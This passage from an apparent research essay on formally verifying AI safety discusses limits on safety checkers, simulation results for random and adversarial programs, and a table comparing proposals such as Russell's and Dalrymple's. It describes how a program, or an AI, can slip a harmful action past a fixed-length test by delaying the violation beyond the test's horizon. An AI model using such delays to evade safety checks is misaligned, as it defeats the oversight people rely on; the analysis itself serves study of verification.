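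The same reasoning applies to real machines, whose memory is finite. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so it starts to repeat itself within 2^m steps, and if it stays safe for that long, it stays safe forever. But a checker that is always right about whether a program stays safe for that long needs on the order of 2^m steps for at least one program. With 100 bits of memory, about enough to store a dozen letters, that could take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

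This bound relies on a program about m bits long that forces the checker to run slowly, but Pérez-Acle doesn't show that the program would run in m bits of memory. A checker that only had to be right about programs that fit the machine might therefore be faster. Franco and Gershenson's result, that checking an agent with limited memory and running time is PSPACE-complete, makes a fast method unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

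Pérez-Acle also proves that an always-correct checker for machines with m bits of memory needs almost m bits of memory. If it needed much less, a program could run the checker within the machine's memory and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. A short proof checker that examines certificates for much larger systems doesn't contradict this result, because it can refuse a program without showing that the program is unsafe.

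### Random programs and hostile ones

Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate methods might judge machines with an arbitrarily small error rate. That rate can't be the chance of error on each program. Suppose a checker tosses coins and, for every program, gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary algorithm could then work through longer and longer sequences of tosses and add up the probability of each verdict. The total for the right verdict would eventually pass 1/2, while the total for the wrong one could never exceed 1/3. The algorithm could therefore decide safety for every program, which is impossible.

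An error rate can still be small on average over a particular mix of programs. To measure this, Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each one by running it for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe.

| Length of test | Share of unsafe 24-instruction programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
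| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps or more | None |

The 8-step test caught every unsafe program that was four instructions long. Two unsafe programs still passed the 64-step test, but no unsafe program of any length passed a test of 128 steps or more, up to the maximum of 4,096.

These results exclude the programs whose safety Pérez-Acle could not determine, and any late violations would most likely be among those. Still, a random program that performs the forbidden operation usually does so almost at once (the median was between step 2 and step 6 at every length), because random instructions rarely combine into a long delay.

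Someone who wants to get past the test can deliberately delay the violation. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number d and then performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d set to 63, it acts at step 129, just after a 128-step test ends. Changing d defeats a test of any fixed length. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps. The tests can catch such a program if the violation comes early enough. A similar program, which acts if it finds a square number of at least one million, failed at step 1,001.

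Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers against adversaries, programs written to contradict them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time limit was always right, but the other seven were wrong about their own adversaries at every limit. One of the seven ran the program for half the time limit. Another searched the code for the forbidden operation and classified its adversary as unsafe, which was wrong because the adversary responded by doing nothing.

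The 1.6 percent figure doesn't apply to AIs or honest programmers, because neither writes code by drawing instructions at random. An AI trying to get a harmful program past a test can set a very long delay before the harm, even if it doesn't know how long the test lasts. Pérez-Acle says that the simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave.

Longer tests can also fail to help even when nobody is being hostile. Tests of 64 steps or more for the requirement to publish the same report whatever the secret wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on their length, and running for longer didn't reduce this. Pérez-Acle examined the 1,024-step and 4,096-step tests in detail. In those tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the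 test stopped.

### The proposals compared

Few of the proposals describe a checker like the kernel's, but similar questions apply to each: what does it guarantee, what is that guarantee relative to, and which safe systems does it leave out?

| Proposal | Guarantee | Relative to | Safe systems it leaves out | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early MIRI | An AI pursues a fixed goal, and so does every version that replaces it | The AI's code and its beliefs about the world | Any successor without a proof, which can include an exact copy | The goal is a good one, and the AI has an explicit goal that engineers can find in its code |
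| Russell | On average, people are no worse off with the machine than without it | A model of human preferences and behaviour | Any machine that doesn't play the assistance game | The machine's model is right, people seldom err, and training produces a machine that plays the game |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Software and devices obey a formal specification | The specification and a description of the hardware | Anything without a proof, probably including most neural networks | The specification captures safety, the hardware matches its description, and no powerful hardware escapes the rule |
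| Dalrymple and colleagues | The AI meets a specification, either for certain or with a bounded chance of failure | A world model | Any system whose risk the verifier can't bound tightly enough | The world model covers every effect that matters |
| Melo and colleagues | Every output passes a judge | The judge's standard | Systems with no time limit, and good outputs that the judge rejects | The judge is right, and a safe substitute output always exists |
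| Nayebi | An agent waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact low | Five reward functions | Agents that behave well without asking | The agent learns these rewards and maximises them almost perfectly |
| Carlson | A control system follows approved rules | The list of rules | AI whose control system is too complex for the tests | The rules are ethical, and each step does what its label says |

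Russell's guarantee fits the scheme least well, because it is a theorem about one kind of machine and doesn't involve testing systems. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, compliant hardware would do much the same job as the kernel's verifier, but with a far more ambitious specification.

Such a scheme can admit more systems in two ways. A better verifier recognises more of the systems that already count as safe, as Sun's patches did for the 403 kernel programs. A looser specification counts more systems as safe. If a regulator raised the permitted chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand, more AI systems would qualify under the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, even though the verifier had not improved and no system had become safer.

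These proposals contain little about O, the set of systems that a scheme must admit to be worth using. Kernel developers can find out whether a program they need is in A by trying to load it. For AI, O would have to contain at least one system capable enough that people would choose it over an unverified rival. Nobody has yet shown that a system as capable as the leading language models can pass any of these checks with a specification that covers the harms people fear.
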